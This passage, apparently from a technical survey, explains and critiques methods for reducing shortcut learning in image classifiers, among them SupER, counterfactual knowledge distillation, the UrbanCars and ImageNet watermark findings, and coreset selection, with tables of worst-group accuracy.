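### Using the superclass to guide attention

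When every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. Liu and colleagues use the name of the superclass, "bird," to resolve this ambiguity. If the task is to distinguish kinds of bird, the background can't be a core feature.

Their method, SupER, works in six steps:

1. CLIP compares the picture with a short text such as "a bird", and the researchers map the regions that make the two match.
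2. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild it. A penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently, so that different numbers capture different properties of the picture.
3. The researchers split the list into two parts and train a classifier on each to predict the class.
4. Another penalty pushes the first classifier to use the regions that CLIP highlighted and the second to use the rest of the picture.
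5. A penalty on large weights encourages the first classifier to use many features instead of relying on a few.
6. At test time, the researchers discard the second classifier.

The text names the superclass, "bird", because CLIP has shortcuts of its own and might focus on the water if the text said "waterbird". "Bird" fits every picture equally, so it can't favour one class over another.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, group DRO and SupER. SupER uses no cue labels.

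| Test | Ordinary | Group DRO | SupER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, about 5% exceptions | 64.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds, no exceptions | 46.4% | 56.5% | 79.7% |
| Spawrious, average of six versions | 64.9% | 68.3% | 82.9% |

SupER is most useful when the training set has no exceptions to the shortcut. On that version of Waterbirds, it came close to the 83.0% reached by a network trained and tested with the backgrounds removed. On the usual version, SupER lowered average accuracy from 90.7% to 87.3%.

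Spawrious is the most relevant of these tests for related classes because all its images show dogs. Using the word "animal" instead of "dog" lowered worst-group accuracy on Spawrious by an average of 4.8 points, so a specific superclass gives better guidance than a broad one.

### Cues shared by a whole superclass

SupER doesn't remove cues on the animal itself. The first classifier can still use a collar or an incidental coat colour, because both lie within the region that CLIP highlights for "dog". For the same reason, it can still use fur texture, which is a core feature for some breeds.

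Liu and colleagues deliberately keep such features. They analyse a linear model with two features of the superclass, either of which might determine the label. With enough data, using both gives the lowest worst-case error. But this error is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them in training, so it is about 5 times as high at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0, and about 50 times as high at 0.99. Using both features guards against choosing the wrong one but doesn't identify which is the shortcut.

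Background cues raise a different problem, because sofas that are equally common with every dog breed can still help a model separate dogs from whales. SupER uses one superclass for a whole task, and the only category that covers both dogs and saxophones is something as broad as "object". Using a separate text for each family of classes would reveal part of the answer during training, which the shared text is meant to avoid.

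CLIP may also have learned that dogs and sofas go together, so its map for "dog" could include the sofa. Liu and colleagues show examples of SupER correcting CLIP's mistakes, and they argue that the correct maps outweigh occasional mistakes. That argument wouldn't apply to a cue that misleads CLIP in most pictures of dogs.

### Correcting the network with altered pictures

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) works without anyone naming the cue in advance. Hackstein and Bender applied it to classes of unequal size. An image generator changes a picture slightly and realistically so that a trained classifier's answer flips, for example from "smiling" to "not smiling". A teacher then labels the altered picture.

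If the teacher's answer also flips, the change affected a core feature. If the teacher still labels the person as smiling, the classifier must have responded to something incidental, such as the lighting. The researchers add the altered pictures to the training set with the teacher's labels and continue training, so that the classifier learns to ignore incidental changes.

The next table gives F1 scores before and after this correction. Each case starts from a classifier trained with balanced batches, and the column headings give the numbers of minority and majority images.

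| Task | 100 and 1,000 | 100 and 3,000 | 200 and 2,000 | 200 and 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 77.6 → 89.6 | 81.3 → 88.4 | 85.0 → 88.0 | 87.3 → 88.7 |
| Male or not | 80.1 → 88.1 | 82.2 → 87.0 | 88.4 → 92.1 | 89.1 → 90.2 |
| Tissue images | 87.8 → 92.0 | 86.8 → 91.5 | 92.7 → 93.6 | 91.5 → 91.5 |

CFKD helped most when the minority class had only 100 images. With 200 minority and 6,000 majority images, the gains were 0 to 1.4 points. This fits the argument that models are more likely to learn accidental cues when a class is small.

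The gains may not all come from removing shortcuts, though. The method calls for a human expert as the teacher, but these experiments used a classifier trained on a better dataset. Its labels therefore gave the corrected network information from data that the other networks didn't have. A useful control would be to have the same teacher label an equal number of ordinary new pictures.

The experiments covered only two-class tasks. With 120 breeds, each picture has 119 possible wrong answers, and the teacher would have to recognize breeds in slightly altered pictures. A teacher without expert knowledge could therefore introduce new errors.

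### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Many tests of these methods involve a single cue, but real pictures usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two cues. A network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. Both match in 90.25% of them, and neither does in 0.25%.

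The researchers measured how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost when one or both cues were misleading. The group DRO networks differed in which cues the researchers had labelled.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
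| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling only one cue more than doubled the loss from the other, as one would expect from the objective. Among city cars on country roads, the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so relying more on the object is an easy way to improve the worst group.

JTT had the same problem because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one epoch, the network mainly used the background, so its mistakes were mostly cars on unusual backgrounds. Giving these images more weight reduced the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds to 8.1 points, but raised the accuracy lost to misleading objects to 13.3. When the first network trained for two epochs, misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy by 23.3 points and misleading objects by 5.3, so JTT had strengthened the background shortcut instead.

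Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet-1k. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the validation pictures do. When the researchers added a watermark with different wording to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The network was therefore responding to the watermark's presence, not its wording. The carton class isn't unusually large, and the shortcut doesn't depend on an overrepresented superclass or on similar classes.

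They then retrained a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures. This reduced its reliance on texture, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 without the altered textures. That difference is only three of the 50 validation pictures of cartons. The watermark lowered overall accuracy by nearly the same amount in both cases, 25.9 points compared with 25.4. The evidence that reducing one shortcut strengthens another is therefore much stronger for UrbanCars than for ImageNet.

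Last Layer Ensemble, proposed in the same paper, trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as a changed background or texture. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test picture shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the losses in the table to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method doesn't need cue labels for individual pictures, but someone must know which kinds of cue to alter. The model could still come to rely more on an unknown cue.

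### Choosing which examples to keep

Another approach is to train on a subset with fewer examples that fit the cue. Examples that break a cue tend to be difficult, so keeping the hardest ones should weaken the spurious correlation. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on ten datasets with known cues. One of their measures of difficulty is how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label.

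The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 40% of the data. The "equal groups" subsets contain, as far as the data allow, the same number of examples for each combination of class and cue. Building these subsets requires cue labels.

| Dataset | Random | Equal groups | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars, both cues | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
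| CelebA hair colour | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| Online comments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |

Keeping the hardest examples helped on Waterbirds and UrbanCars but not on the other two datasets. In the online comments, the hardest examples had a weaker spurious correlation than a random sample, but training on them led to lower worst-group accuracy. A less biased training set therefore doesn't guarantee a network that relies less on the spurious cue.

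Small subsets are especially risky. A subset of the easiest examples can give high average accuracy while leaving out most exceptions to the cue. The hardest examples include more exceptions, but Dharmasiri and colleagues found that small subsets of them often gave poor worst-group accuracy. Even when each group had the same number of pictures, choosing the hardest ones generally worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worked worse.

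The researchers suspect that many of the hardest examples are mislabelled or too unusual to be useful. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in some of the smallest subsets. If cue labels aren't available, they suggest favouring difficult examples but keeping enough data to match the average accuracy of a random subset of similar size. For closely related animals, having an expert check the labels first would also be sensible, because a picture of a domestic ferret labelled "black-footed ferret" may be mistaken for a valuable hard example.
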